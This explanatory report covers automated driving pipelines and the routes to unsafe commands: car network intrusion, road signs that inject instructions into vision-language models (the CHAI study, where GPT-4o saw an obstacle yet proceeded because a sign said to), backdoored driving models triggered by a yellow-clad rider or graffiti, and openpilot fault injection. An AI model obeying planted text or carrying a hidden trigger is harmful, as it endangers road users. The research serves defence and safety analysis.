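# How unexpected commands from a driving system could lead to car hijacking, traffic-rule violations and mass accidents

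## How a driving system turns decisions into movement

A driving system is the software and computers that perceive the road, choose a path and send commands to a car's steering, brakes and motor. It may assist a driver or replace one. A command is an instruction such as a steering angle or an acceleration, and a device called an actuator, such as a steering motor or a brake unit, turns it into movement. The car normally carries out the command, so a wrong one can move it into another lane, through a red light or into the vehicle in front. Wrong commands can come from faults or from people who break into the car's computers or mislead its cameras, sometimes to choose where the car goes. Because thousands of cars may run the same software, one failure can affect many of them at the same time.

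### From the camera image to the brakes

A car is travelling on a motorway at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). Fifty metres ahead, in the same lane, another car is travelling at 20 metres per second. The first car has to slow down by 5 metres per second and should end up about 40 metres behind the second, which is the distance it covers in two seconds at the lower speed.

*Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Hamon and colleagues, 2021), a report by two European Union bodies, describes the usual sequence as perception, planning and control. Perception turns raw sensor readings into a description of the surroundings. Cameras supply colour and detail but estimate distance poorly. Radar measures distance and relative motion and works in bad weather, though it is less suited to stationary objects. Lidar, which scans the scene with lasers,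 measures depth precisely but records no colour. The software merges these readings, draws a box around the shape ahead, labels it a car and follows it from frame to frame to estimate its speed. For the car on the motorway, the result is roughly "car, same lane, 50 metres, closing at 5 metres per second", plus a prediction of where that car will be over the next few seconds.

Planning works at three scales. Route planning treats the road map as a network of junctions and road segments, and finds the route to the destination with the lowest total distance or travel time. Behaviour planning selects a manoeuvre, in this case following instead of overtaking. Motion planning then produces a trajectory, usually a series of positions, called waypoints, that the car should pass through. The trajectory must be physically possible at the car's current speed, safe, lawful and reasonably smooth.

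The car can give up 10 metres of gap while it removes a closing speed of 5 metres per second, so it needs a steady deceleration of 5² / (2 × 10) = 1.25 metres per second squared for four seconds. Its waypoints at one-second intervals lie about 24.4, 47.5, 69.4 and 90 metres ahead, compared with 25, 50, 75 and 100 at unchanged speed. The next stage slows the car because the distance between waypoints shrinks, and it would steer if the waypoints shifted sideways.

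Control turns waypoints into commands. A common method is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which repeatedly compares a target with a measurement. If *e* is the target speed minus the measured speed, then

acceleration command = K₁ · e + K₂ · ∫ e dt + K₃ · de/dt

where engineers tune the three constants. The first term responds to the present error. The second responds to error that has built up over time, for instance because the road runs downhill, and the third to how fast the error is changing, which damps overshoot. After one second the target speed in the example is 23.75 metres per second. If the wheel sensors report 24, the error is −0.25 and the first term asks for more braking. An alternative, model predictive control, uses a model of the car to forecast its response and picks commands accordingly. It takes more computation but handles delays better. Dede and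 colleagues note that the relation between command and movement is easy to model at low speed and much harder at high speed.

The whole cycle repeats many times a second. Tesla's system processes camera images at about 36 frames per second, or one every 27.7 milliseconds (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*). The car in the example travels about 70 centimetres in that time. A decision to slow down is therefore a stream of small commands, and the next cycle can often correct a single bad one. To be dangerous, an error usually has to persist or be very large.

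### Separate modules or one learned model

In a modular system, each stage is a separate piece of software with a defined output. Engineers can read the list of detected objects, the predicted movements, the chosen manoeuvre and the trajectory. If the car fails to slow for a car ahead, they look for the first output that was wrong. The fault is probably in perception if the system didn't detect the car ahead, or in planning if it detected the car correctly but chose a trajectory that runs through it. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes being able to pinpoint the faulty module as the main advantage of the design.

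The drawback of a modular design is that one module's errors pass to the modules after it. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) gives the example of a misclassified traffic light that leads to a wrong path and potentially a collision. The interfaces between modules also discard information, since a bounding box and a label leave out much of the scene that a planner could have used.

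An end-to-end system replaces the separate stages with one learned model, which maps sensor data to a path or directly to steering and acceleration. As early as 1989, a small neural network called ALVINN steered a vehicle using a laser range finder and a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels. In 2021, Dede and colleagues still considered learned motion planners too immature for commercial cars. Nebot and Berrio Perez place the turning point for commercial use in 2024, when version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network. They say developers commonly train such models first to imitate human drivers, then to improve on rare and dangerous situations through trial and reward.

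Such a model is harder to inspect because engineers can see the images that go in and the path or command that comes out, but the values in between have no fixed meaning. Engineers can also train the model to produce extra outputs, such as detected objects or estimated depth. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) credits this approach with making some models easier to interpret and more robust. But the extra outputs are indirect evidence of how the model computes its path. Unless it computes the path from those outputs, it can mark the car ahead correctly and still produce a path that does not slow for it.

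The two designs also overlap. Some developers keep recognisable perception, prediction and planning parts but train them together. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that many learned models predict waypoints, which a conventional controller converts into steering and acceleration commands. In those systems, engineers can inspect the waypoints and the final commands even when they cannot determine the reasons for them.

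### The in-vehicle network and the actuators

A command to slow down reaches the brakes over the in-vehicle network, the car's internal wiring and protocols. The network carries messages between control units, small computers that each handle a function such as braking, steering or the airbags. A modern car may contain as many as 70 of them. One long-established protocol is the Controller Area Network (CAN), which the supplier Bosch began to develop in 1983.

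On a CAN network, the control units share a pair of wires and every unit receives every message. When two units transmit at once, the message with the higher priority continues and the other waits. Each message carries a label, a checksum and, in the classic version, up to eight bytes of data. The label marks the message's priority and usually its type of content. The checksum reveals whether interference damaged the message in transit, but not whether the message was already wrong when it was sent. The basic format also has no field that proves which unit sent a message, so unless the manufacturer has added such a check, the brake unit has little more than the label to identify the sender.

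The brake unit converts the requested deceleration into pressure at the wheels, and in an electric car the motor may provide part of the braking by recovering energy. Wheel sensors measure the new speed and send it back over the network to the controller, completing the feedback loop.

All this depends on actuators that respond to electrical signals. Drive-by-wire also replaces the mechanical connection between the driver's controls and the car with electronics. An electronic accelerator pedal sends a signal instead of pulling a cable to the engine, and steer-by-wire removes the column between the steering wheel and the road wheels. A driving system does not need steer-by-wire, because ordinary electric power steering already has a motor that can turn the wheels on command. But ordinary power steering keeps the column, which lets the driver physically resist the motor. Without a column, the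 driver's own steering passes through electronics too. Early by-wire designs kept a mechanical backup, whereas newer ones rely on duplicated sensors, computers and actuators.

### Authority and the levels of automation

The driver's pedal, the driving system and the emergency brake can all request braking. A component's authority is how much of the car's movement it can command, and whether another component can overrule it. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* describes how openpilot, an open-source driving assistant from comma.ai, uses a separate interface unit to decide whether commands may enter the car's network. The unit allows commands, including braking requests, once cruise control is switched on. It must block them as soon as the driver presses the brake pedal, which ends the driving software's authority.

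The level of automation determines how much authority a person keeps. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering body SAE International, sets out the standard scale of six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation everywhere). The levels depend on the roles that the design assigns to the human, the driving system and the rest of the vehicle. They apply to the feature in use, so one car can operate at different levels during the same trip. Automatic emergency braking does not count as driving automation, because it intervenes only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged.

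At Level 2 the driving system steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, even though Nebot and Berrio Perez describe it as able to perform the entire driving task to a chosen destination. The driver must watch the road and be ready to take over instantly. Under the SAE definitions, someone who stops watching still has the role of driver and is still supposed to catch the system's errors, even though nobody is then watching for them.

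At Level 4 the car drives without a human driver within set conditions, such as a defined area. If something fails, the driving system has to bring the car to a state of minimal risk, for instance by stopping. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had 4,488 driverless vehicles in November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The set conditions can change quickly. Waymo allowed its cars onto freeways in five of its 13 US operating areas until it paused all freeway driving that month (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

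When a Level 2 system sends a wrong braking command, an attentive driver may press the accelerator in time. A Level 4 car may have nobody in the driver's seat, so another component has to correct the same command.

### Links to the maker and to remote staff

Driving systems also depend on computers and people outside the car. Rivian's vehicles, for example, record selected events and upload them. The company uses these recordings to train its driving model, then sends the new version to the fleet in an over-the-air update, meaning software delivered by radio. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that in Tesla's 2025 robotaxi pilot in Austin, remote operators could observe the vehicles and potentially intervene. In remote assistance, staff outside a driverless car advise or direct it. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists terms for remote support among the main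 additions to that year's standard.

Any of these links can change where a car goes without carrying a steering angle. A new destination changes the route plan, and advice from remote staff can change the manoeuvre. An update can change every stage from perception to control in every car that installs it, so whoever controls the update process has more authority than any single component on board.

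### What makes a command unexpected

An unexpected command is one that is unsafe, unlawful or unwanted in the situation where it is sent, even if its value is normal. Four tests help identify such a command by checking its value, timing, context and sender. A command can fail any one of these tests while passing the other three.

Suppose a car reaches a gentle motorway bend that requires turning the steering wheel a few degrees. The driving system sends a command with the right timing and direction but the wrong value, a quarter-turn, which would exceed the tyres' grip at that speed.

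The timing of a command also matters. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the car from the earlier example stops in about 78 metres, which is soon enough to avoid a stationary queue 100 metres ahead. If the same command takes effect one second late, the car travels 25 metres before it starts braking and hits the queue at about 5 metres per second (18 km/h).

A command can be within the normal range and arrive without delay but still be wrong for the situation. For example, a driving system might send a mild acceleration command while the car is waiting at a traffic light. This is ordinary driving if the light is green, but if it is red, the car would violate traffic rules and might cause a collision.

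The sender test is the least intuitive because a command can fail it without doing immediate harm. For example, the entertainment unit, which isn't authorized to use the brakes, might send the gentle braking command that the traffic ahead requires. The car would slow correctly, but an unauthorized component would have controlled the brakes, and its next command might be less suitable.

Some of these failures are harder to detect than others. A brake unit can check whether a value is within a fixed range, and it can detect a stale message if messages carry a time or a counter. Verifying the sender requires some form of authentication. Commands that are wrong for the context are the hardest to detect, because a brake unit has no description of the road to check them against.

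### Different causes, same command

Dede and colleagues divide threats to the AI in these systems into intentional and unintentional ones. These can be further separated into four causes, each of which calls for a different repair. In an attack, someone gains access to the car's software, its network or the servers behind it, and sends or alters commands. In deception, someone manipulates what the sensors detect, so that the car's own, unaltered driving system reaches a wrong conclusion. A software defect is a mistake in the code, the training or the stored data. A hardware fault is a physical failure, such as a damaged sensor or a broken connection. The causes can be hard to tell apart. Snow on a stop sign may cause the same misreading as a deliberate alteration, but because nobody intended it, the problem is better treated as a defect in perception.

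Different causes can produce an identical command. For example, the brake unit may receive a command to brake at 4 metres per second squared on a clear motorway with a lorry close behind. An intruder may have sent it. A picture beside the road may have led the perception software to report a stopped car, the planner may have applied a record of a closed lane to the wrong lane, or a failing radar may have reported an object where there was none. Checking the sender only partly separates these cases, because an intruder who has altered the driving system itself sends commands from the legitimate source.

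The sequence from cause to accident is compromise, command, movement and outcome. Compromise covers any of the four causes, including those with no attacker. It produces an unexpected command, which the actuators turn into movement. The outcome depends on what surrounds the car. If the lorry driver has left enough room, the sudden braking causes a delay of a few seconds. Otherwise, the lorry hits the car, and the vehicles behind the lorry may crash too.

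## How a driving system comes to send wrong commands

Wrong commands can reach a car's actuators in four ways. An intruder can take over a control unit or the in-vehicle network. Someone with no access to the car can put a misleading object in front of its cameras. An attacker can tamper with the driving model before the car receives it. The software may also contain an accidental defect. A network intruder may send the wrong command from another component without touching the driving system. In the other cases, the driving system itself sends the command, so the brake unit receives it from the component it is designed to take commands from.

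### Breaking into a control unit or the network

Karl Koscher and colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego, showed in *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010) that an intruder connected to a car's internal network could override all its computer control systems, including those for the engine and the brakes. The researchers could apply or release individual brakes regardless of what the driver did with the pedal.

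Critics objected that an attacker who can plug equipment into a car could just as easily cut its brake lines. Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues accepted the objection and, in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (2011), looked for attacks that require no direct contact with the car. Their test car was a moderately priced saloon with fewer than 30 control units, and the manufacturer had built between 100,000 and 200,000 of that model in a year. They found weaknesses in the CD player, the Bluetooth link for hands-free calls, the cellular connection and a device that mechanics plug into cars for diagnosis, and each one gave them complete control of the car's electronic systems.

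The attacks required very different kinds of access. The CD attack worked only if someone played a doctored disc. The cellular attack worked at long range and gave the driver no sign of the break-in. An attacker using their own Bluetooth device had to stay near the car, for between 15 minutes and 13.5 hours in three trials. Using an infected phone that the driver had already connected to the car avoided that wait. The mechanics' device had the greatest reach, because an infected one could compromise every car it was used on and spread to similar devices nearby.

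An attack on a CD player could reach the brakes because the car's networks were connected. The car had several CAN networks, and a few control units belonged to more than one so that they could pass messages between them. An intruder who took over any unit on one network could use these shared units to reach the others. Industry experts told Checkoway and colleagues that manufacturers had often separated the networks for bandwidth and integration, not necessarily for security.

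Basic CAN messages do not authenticate their sender, so the brake unit in such a car cannot detect that a request came from the wrong component. A driving system on the same network could detect the request only indirectly, from a drop in speed when it had not requested braking. A simple speed controller would respond by requesting more acceleration, which would work against the braking.

Electronics control more of the car now than they did in 2011, when steering was one of the few functions that computers usually did not control. In 2015 researchers remotely took over functions of a Jeep on a public highway. In 2025 the Budapest security company PCAutomotive remotely turned the steering wheel of a moving 2020 Nissan Leaf, according to Electrek's *Hackers turn Nissan LEAF into full scale RC car* (2025). SecurityWeek's *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover* (2025) describes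 a series of weaknesses that made the takeover possible. But the company did not gain control of the accelerator or the brakes, according to Centro's *Hackers Figure Out How To Remote Control Nissan Leaf Over The Internet* (2025). How much of a car an intruder can control therefore depends on which actuators accept electronic requests and which of those the compromised component can reach.

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes cyber security a condition for approving a vehicle. Manufacturers must show an independent assessor that they can identify and manage cyber security risks. Automotive World's *Does the US approach to cyber security make WP.29 redundant* gives July 2022 as the starting date for new vehicle types and July 2024 for all newly produced vehicles. The rule applies in the EU, the UK and Japan, among others, but not in the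 United States. It came too late for a 2020 Leaf, and older cars will remain on the road for years. Even for newer cars, an assessment of the manufacturer's process cannot guarantee that there is no exploitable flaw.

### Signs that a model reads as instructions

A printed sign can change a driving system's commands without anyone touching the car or its software. The attack works on vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Researchers want to use these models for driving because they can reason about rare situations missing from the training data. But a model that can read a road sign can also read a poster and may treat its words as an instruction.

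In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5 8B. They ran both inside DriveLM, a research driving system that gives a model six camera images, asks it a chain of questions about the scene and then asks for an action, such as braking or turning left. In one scene, the car is stopped at a crossing while pedestrians walk in front of it, and the attacker wants it to drive on. The researchers digitally added signs to road photographs from a public dataset.

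They also printed signs for a trial with a small robotic vehicle. A second robot blocked its path, so the correct decision was to stop. They took photographs with the vehicle's camera in varied lighting and positions, and recorded how often each model chose to proceed.

| Test | Model | Attacker's chosen action, no sign | Attacker's chosen action, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road photographs | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
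| Road photographs | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small vehicle, sign on the robot ahead | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Small vehicle, sign on the robot ahead | InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small vehicle, sign beside the path | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Small vehicle, sign beside the path | InternVL | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The effect on GPT-4o is large in every test. The evidence for InternVL on road photographs is weaker, because the model gave the attacker's answer in a third of cases with no sign present. The rates with and without the sign also each have a reported spread of about 15 percentage points either side, so their ranges overlap. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability on unfamiliar images to its better text recognition. If they are right, improving a model's text recognition could make it more vulnerable.

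GPT-4o still stopped for pedestrians when an attacker held up a sign reading "Go Onward" at a crossing. In a trial with the small vehicle where the attack succeeded, the model described the robot ahead and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but chose to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe. It had perceived the scene correctly and chosen the wrong manoeuvre. The later stages of the driving system handle such a decision like any other decision to proceed, and the vehicle accelerates normally.

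The attacker must be able to place a sign within the camera's view and test signs on the same model beforehand. Burbano and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the model's instructions, perhaps from product documents or a leak. A successful sign could affect any car that uses the model and passes the spot. The road-photograph results in the table come from scenes that the researchers did not use to design the signs.

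None of the driving tests ran in a closed-loop simulation, in which each decision changes what the camera records next. The study's only closed-loop simulation involved a drone choosing a rooftop to land on. The drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but landed on the dangerous one in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign.

These models differ greatly from the driving systems in deployed cars. Both models were off-the-shelf products with no special training for driving. Burbano and colleagues expect that such training alone would not remove the weakness, but they did not test this. A network that turns images directly into a path produces no intermediate text answer that a sign could change, although other images may still mislead it.

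General-purpose models, including ones far newer than GPT-4o, are also still poor drivers. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested four of them by having them drive a real Toyota Corolla around cones in a car park at low speed. The car could keep moving while a model computed its next command, so slow answers put the model at a disadvantage. Only GPT-6 Astra finished the course, on its second attempt, and no other attempt got past halfway.

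Alvaro Cardenas, one of the leaders of the CHAI study, expects vision-language models to play a major role in future robots and vehicles, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*. A car that relies on such a model could not simply ignore written text, because road workers use signs to direct traffic.

### Models altered before they reach the car

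A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone builds into a model during training. The model performs normally until a particular trigger appears, then produces the output the attacker chose. To plant a backdoor, an attacker must influence the training data or the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Developers create openings for this when they adapt published models or train on recordings from outside suppliers. The trigger must then appear in front of the car, either by chance or because the attacker put it there.

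*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) tested a driving system in which a video world model predicts the next few camera images from the last few, and a second part uses that prediction to choose the car's waypoints. The researchers altered 5% of the clips in the world model's additional training, and it learned to predict an empty road when an oncoming delivery rider in yellow appeared. They did not tamper with the second part or its training data.

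On clips with the rider, the altered model left the rider out of all four predicted images 92.5% of the time, compared with 18.8% for a model trained on clean clips. In 86.2% of cases, the rider disappeared and the system chose to keep going when it should have slowed, stopped or given way, compared with 12.5% for the clean system. Altering 2.5% of the training clips was enough to raise the rate of this combined error to 70%. A rider in blue caused the failure in 24.6% of cases and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%, so the backdoor responded mainly, but not only, to its intended trigger.

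On clips without the rider, the altered system's waypoints were slightly more accurate than the clean system's, so a developer who checked only normal driving would have had no reason to be suspicious.

The study tested only one open-source system and one kind of trigger, using recorded front-camera clips. No car drove the predicted paths, so Shuai and colleagues could not count collisions. Their appendix lists 28 clips for testing the attack at the 5% level, but neither 92.5% nor 86.2% corresponds to a whole number of clips out of 28, so it is unclear how many trials the percentages represent.

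Other backdoors need more than one trigger. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor in DriveVLM, a vision-language model for driving, that activates when the model receives both an image with certain graffiti and an instruction in a different language from usual. The researchers created it by altering between 2.5% and 10% of the training data. On average, the larger version of the model gave the attacker's output in 90% of trials with both triggers, with no false activations. Its answers to ordinary questions also matched the reference answers more closely than before, but this comparison measures wording, which is weak evidence of how a car would move.

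The need for a text trigger also makes the attack harder to carry out. *FlowHijack* (2026) argues that an attacker cannot easily insert words into a user's instruction unnoticed, and instead uses everyday objects, such as an upturned cup, as triggers. It attacks vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into movement. Its experiments in simulation and on a real robot arm are evidence that a backdoor can change physical movement, though moving objects on a table is much simpler than driving in traffic.

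The behaviour of other road users can also be a trigger. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) describes a backdoor in end-to-end driving models that causes a sudden left turn when nearby cars move in a particular pattern. To trigger it deliberately, an attacker would have to coordinate several vehicles around the target.

If someone tampers with the model during training, the developer signs and releases it without knowing about the backdoor, so a check of the update's digital signature would succeed. Someone who replaced the weights after release would still have to get past that check. The car's controller receives a smooth and plausible path. In Shuai and colleagues' system, even the predicted video looks normal because it shows a clear road, and only a comparison with the real scene would reveal the missing rider.

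### Defects with no attacker

The same experiments also recorded unsafe decisions without an attack, so an unsafe command alone does not show that a system has been attacked. InternVL's output was to drive towards the robot blocking its path in 17.4% of the photographs without a sign. The clean system in the BadDreamer study kept going when it should have slowed or given way in 17.5% of the clips with the rider. Both were research systems, so these rates are weak evidence of how production cars behave.

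A defect can make a driving system send wrong commands when conditions expose it, even if no attacker has access to the car. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of failures in robots and vehicles, explains how a minor error can grow as it passes from perception to decision and then to movement. The modules rarely pass on how uncertain their results are, so a system may commit to a manoeuvre when it should slow down and look again. Many failures are not caused by a single broken component.

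In the earlier motorway example, the car is travelling at 25 metres per second, 50 metres behind a car that is doing 20. Suppose that rain on the lens causes perception to estimate the other car's speed at 22 metres per second. To end up two seconds behind a car at that speed, the car needs a gap of 44 metres, so the planner calculates a deceleration of 3² / (2 × 6) = 0.75 metres per second squared, when the real situation requires 1.25.

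After four seconds the car has slowed to 22 metres per second, but the gap is 36 metres instead of 44 and is still shrinking by 2 metres every second. If perception measures the gap correctly, the car brakes harder over the next few cycles and the error does no harm. If the same fault also prevents perception from detecting that the gap is shrinking, the cars collide 18 seconds later, although every command was mild. The planner could have allowed for a slower car ahead from the start if perception had given its speed estimate with a margin of error of a few metres per second.

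A driving system can send commands that are valid in themselves but wrong for the situation, which the brake unit cannot check. A defective update can put the same fault into many cars at once.

Ma and colleagues report in a survey that such failures have already killed people. Driving systems have misclassified pedestrians, or missed obstacles in rare lighting or weather, and high-speed collisions followed. The statement is general, so it does not establish how often each kind of defect causes a crash.

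### How the routes compare

| Route | Access needed | Possible reach | Simulation or recorded data | Test vehicles and robots | Public roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control unit or network | A weakness in the car, its wireless links or workshop equipment | One car, or many of the same model | Not needed for the main findings | Control of production cars | Demonstration on a Jeep in 2015 |
| Deceptive sign | A place in the camera's view and knowledge of the model | Cars with that model that pass the sign | Wrong decisions on road photographs | Wrong decisions on photographs from a small vehicle | No case in these studies |
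| Altered model | Training data or weights, then a trigger in the scene | Every car with that model, wherever the trigger appears | Unsafe paths on recorded clips | Robot arm only | No case in these studies |
| Ordinary defect | None | Every car with that software in similar conditions | Unsafe decisions in tests without an attack | Unsafe decisions in tests without an attack | Fatal collisions |

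Ordinary defects, which require no attacker, have the strongest evidence of actual harm. Among deliberate attacks, network compromise has by far the strongest evidence, because researchers have repeatedly taken over functions of production cars. Those demonstrations relied on weaknesses in particular models. They show that an attack is possible, but not how often criminals attempt one.

The evidence on signs and backdoors is less direct, and it comes from models that differ from those in deployed cars. A sign affects only the traffic at one place, but a backdoor could reach every car that installs the model. A backdoor is also much harder to use than a sign, because the attacker has to influence the model before release and then depends on a trigger to activate it.

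The success rates in these studies are not crash probabilities. BadDreamer's 86.2% applies only when the altered model is already in the car and the rider is in view. Estimating collision risk would also require knowing how often both conditions occur and how often the driver, the rider or another part of the car prevents the impact, neither of which Shuai and colleagues measured.

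## Why commands within permitted limits can still cause a crash

*Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues, 2022) tested a version of openpilot that could request at most 2 metres per second squared of acceleration and 3.5 of braking. These limits should give the driver time to react. Drivers accelerate and brake this hard in ordinary traffic, but doing either can still cause a collision if the car is in the wrong place.

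### The same command in different situations

The *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a hazard analysis method, defines an unsafe control action as one that leads to a hazard "in a particular context and worst-case environment". One of its examples is an aircraft's automatic wheel brake. The brake is meant to slow the aircraft after touchdown, but the same command during take-off can stop the aircraft from gaining enough speed. Engineers would not have included the brake command in the design if it were always unsafe, so judging its safety requires knowing the conditions in which the computer sends it.

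The handbook lists four ways a command can be unsafe. The system may send it when it should not, fail to send it when it should, send it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or too late. A missing command is easy to overlook. If a car holds a steady speed towards a stationary vehicle because the system never sent a braking request, each message on the car's network still looks like normal cruising.

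| Command | Harmless situation | Dangerous situation | Possible accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate acceleration | The road ahead is clear | The car is closing on slower traffic | Collision with the car ahead |
| Firm braking | Nobody is close behind | A vehicle is following closely | Collision from behind |
| Slight steering | The road bends the same way | The road is straight and the car is near the lane edge | Collision with a barrier or a car alongside |

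In each row, the command can have the same value in both situations. A fixed limit on that value can rule out extreme movements, but it cannot block the command in one situation and allow it in the other.

### Headway time, time to collision and time to hazard

Headway time is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the following vehicle's speed. A car travelling at 25 metres per second, 25 metres behind another, has a headway time of one second. If both cars brake equally hard until they stop, the follower avoids a collision only if its driver starts braking within one second of the car in front. The driver has more time if the follower brakes harder than the car in front, and less if it cannot brake as hard, as with a heavy lorry.

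Time to collision is how long two cars would take to make contact if neither changed speed. It equals the gap between them divided by the closing speed, which is the difference between their speeds. When both cars travel at the same speed, time to collision is undefined, even if they are very close together. Headway time does measure this danger, because it indicates how little time the follower has if the car in front brakes.

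Time to hazard is the time between the first wrong command and the moment the situation becomes dangerous. Zhou and colleagues describe it as the maximum time available for detecting and correcting the problem. In that time, the driver has to notice that something is wrong, decide what to do and move a foot or hand, and the car then has to respond. This time depends on what counts as a hazard. Zhou and colleagues included following too closely, stopping with no vehicle ahead and leaving the lane, all of which can occur without an accident.

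### A car closing on slower traffic

A car is travelling at 60 mph (26.8 metres per second), 50 metres behind one travelling at 35 mph (15.6 metres per second). Its headway time is 50 / 26.8, or about 1.9 seconds. The closing speed is 11.2 metres per second, so the time to collision is 50 / 11.2, or about 4.5 seconds. Braking immediately at about 1.25 metres per second squared would just prevent a collision.

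The driving system instead accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. In *t* seconds the car now gains 11.2*t* metres on the car ahead from the original speed difference and another *t*² metres from the acceleration. Contact comes when

11.2*t* + *t*² = 50

which gives *t* = 3.4 seconds. The wrong command has removed about a second from the time to contact, and it has raised the closing speed at impact from 25 to about 40 mph.

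A driver who starts braking 2.5 seconds after the wrong command has 0.9 seconds left before the cars would touch. By then, the gap has shrunk to 15.8 metres and the closing speed has grown to 16.2 metres per second. Avoiding contact requires a deceleration equal to the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap, or 16.2² / (2 × 15.8) = 8.3 metres per second squared. The National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025), a US handbook for road designers, gives an average of 5.4 metres per second squared when drivers brake for an unexpected obstacle on a surface with good grip. At that rate, the car would still be travelling about 21 mph faster than the one ahead when it hit it.

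If the car had held its speed, the same driver would have needed to brake at only 2.8 metres per second squared. The faulty acceleration turned a routine slowdown into a crash without exceeding openpilot's limit.

The example also shows what time to hazard means in practice. If the hazard begins when braking at 5.4 metres per second squared can no longer prevent contact, it begins 2.1 seconds after the wrong command, and the collision follows at 3.4 seconds. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react is too late, even though the cars are still almost 16 metres apart.

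### Why steering errors leave less time

A car has much less space beside it than in front of it. A typical motorway lane is about 3.6 metres wide and a car about 1.8, so a centred car has roughly 0.9 metres on each side. On a straight road at 60 mph, a wrong steering command might produce a sideways acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the same as the car needs to follow a gentle bend with a radius of about 720 metres. The sideways distance is half the acceleration times the time squared, so the car would reach the lane line in √(2 × 0.9 / 1) ≈ 1.3 seconds.

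The driver has to act sooner than that, because straightening the wheels does not stop the car's sideways movement. If the driver corrects with an equal steering movement in the opposite direction, the car travels as far sideways during the correction as it did during the error. To stay in the lane, the driver must therefore start correcting within 0.95 seconds, when the car has moved 0.45 metres. If the driver waits 2.5 seconds, the car has already moved more than 3 metres and is entirely in the next lane.

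Leaving the lane does not always cause an accident, since the next lane may be empty. But a barrier or another car may be less than a metre beyond the line.

### Wrong commands in a simulated openpilot

In an early fault-injection study of openpilot, Zhou and colleagues connected the software to a driving simulator and deliberately replaced some of its commands with wrong ones to observe the effects. The simulated car cruised at 60 mph and approached another car from 50, 70 or 100 metres away. The car ahead drove at 35 or 50 mph, or changed from one speed to the other. The worked example above uses one of these starting positions.

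The main condition consisted of 1,440 simulations, 240 for each of six kinds of wrong command, and all the commands had values within openpilot's limits. Hazards occurred in 83.4% of these simulations and accidents in 44.5%. Neither occurred in simulations without wrong commands.

| Wrong command | Hazards | Accidents | Average time to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 66.7% | 66.7% | 5.0 s |
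| Braking | 96.2% | 0% | 2.8 s |
| Steering left | 37.5% | 0.4% | 1.3 s |
| Steering right | 100% | 100% | 1.4 s |
| Acceleration and steering | 100% | 100% | 1.5 s |
| Braking and steering | 100% | 0% | 2.8 s |

Steering to the right always ended in an accident, but steering to the left did so only once in 240 runs. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the road, which curved to the left, and to the car's starting lane, which was closer to the right-hand guardrail. These surroundings changed the outcome far more than the size of the command did.

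The zero for braking also needs careful interpretation, because the four traffic scenarios varied only the behaviour of the car ahead. They provide little evidence about sudden braking when another car is following closely. Zhou and colleagues counted a needless stop as a hazard because it could lead to a rear-end collision.

Steering hazards arose after 1.3 to 1.5 seconds on average unless the car was also braking. That is less than the 2.5 seconds Zhou and colleagues assumed a driver needs to react. Openpilot raised no alert in 99.7% of the hazardous runs, and its forward collision warning never activated.

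The simulated driver had little influence on the main results, preventing one hazard in the 1,440 runs. It reacted to an alert, to a command beyond openpilot's limits or to a speed more than 10% above the set speed, but not to the sight of a car getting closer. In the acceleration runs, the average time to hazard was twice the assumed reaction time, so a driver watching the road might have prevented many of those collisions.

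A comparison set used larger wrong commands, which the simulated driver could notice. The driver prevented 83.3% of the hazards from acceleration and halved the collisions. But the driver's emergency braking created new hazards in 66.7% of those runs, for example by stopping the car in the middle of a lane. The driver prevented no hazards in the runs with steering alone.

Zhou and colleagues did not simulate automatic emergency braking, which might have prevented some collisions with the car ahead. They also did not simulate the firmware checks in openpilot's interface unit, but these would probably have made less difference because the wrong commands in the main condition were already within the same limits.

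In the simulation, the car also touched or crossed a lane line about once every two seconds even without wrong commands, which Zhou and colleagues consider a defect in the control software. A real car that kept to the middle of its lane would have had more room for a steering error. The 83.4% figure therefore applies to an older version of one system under deliberately unfavourable conditions and does not measure the risk of driving with openpilot today.

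### How long a driver takes to react

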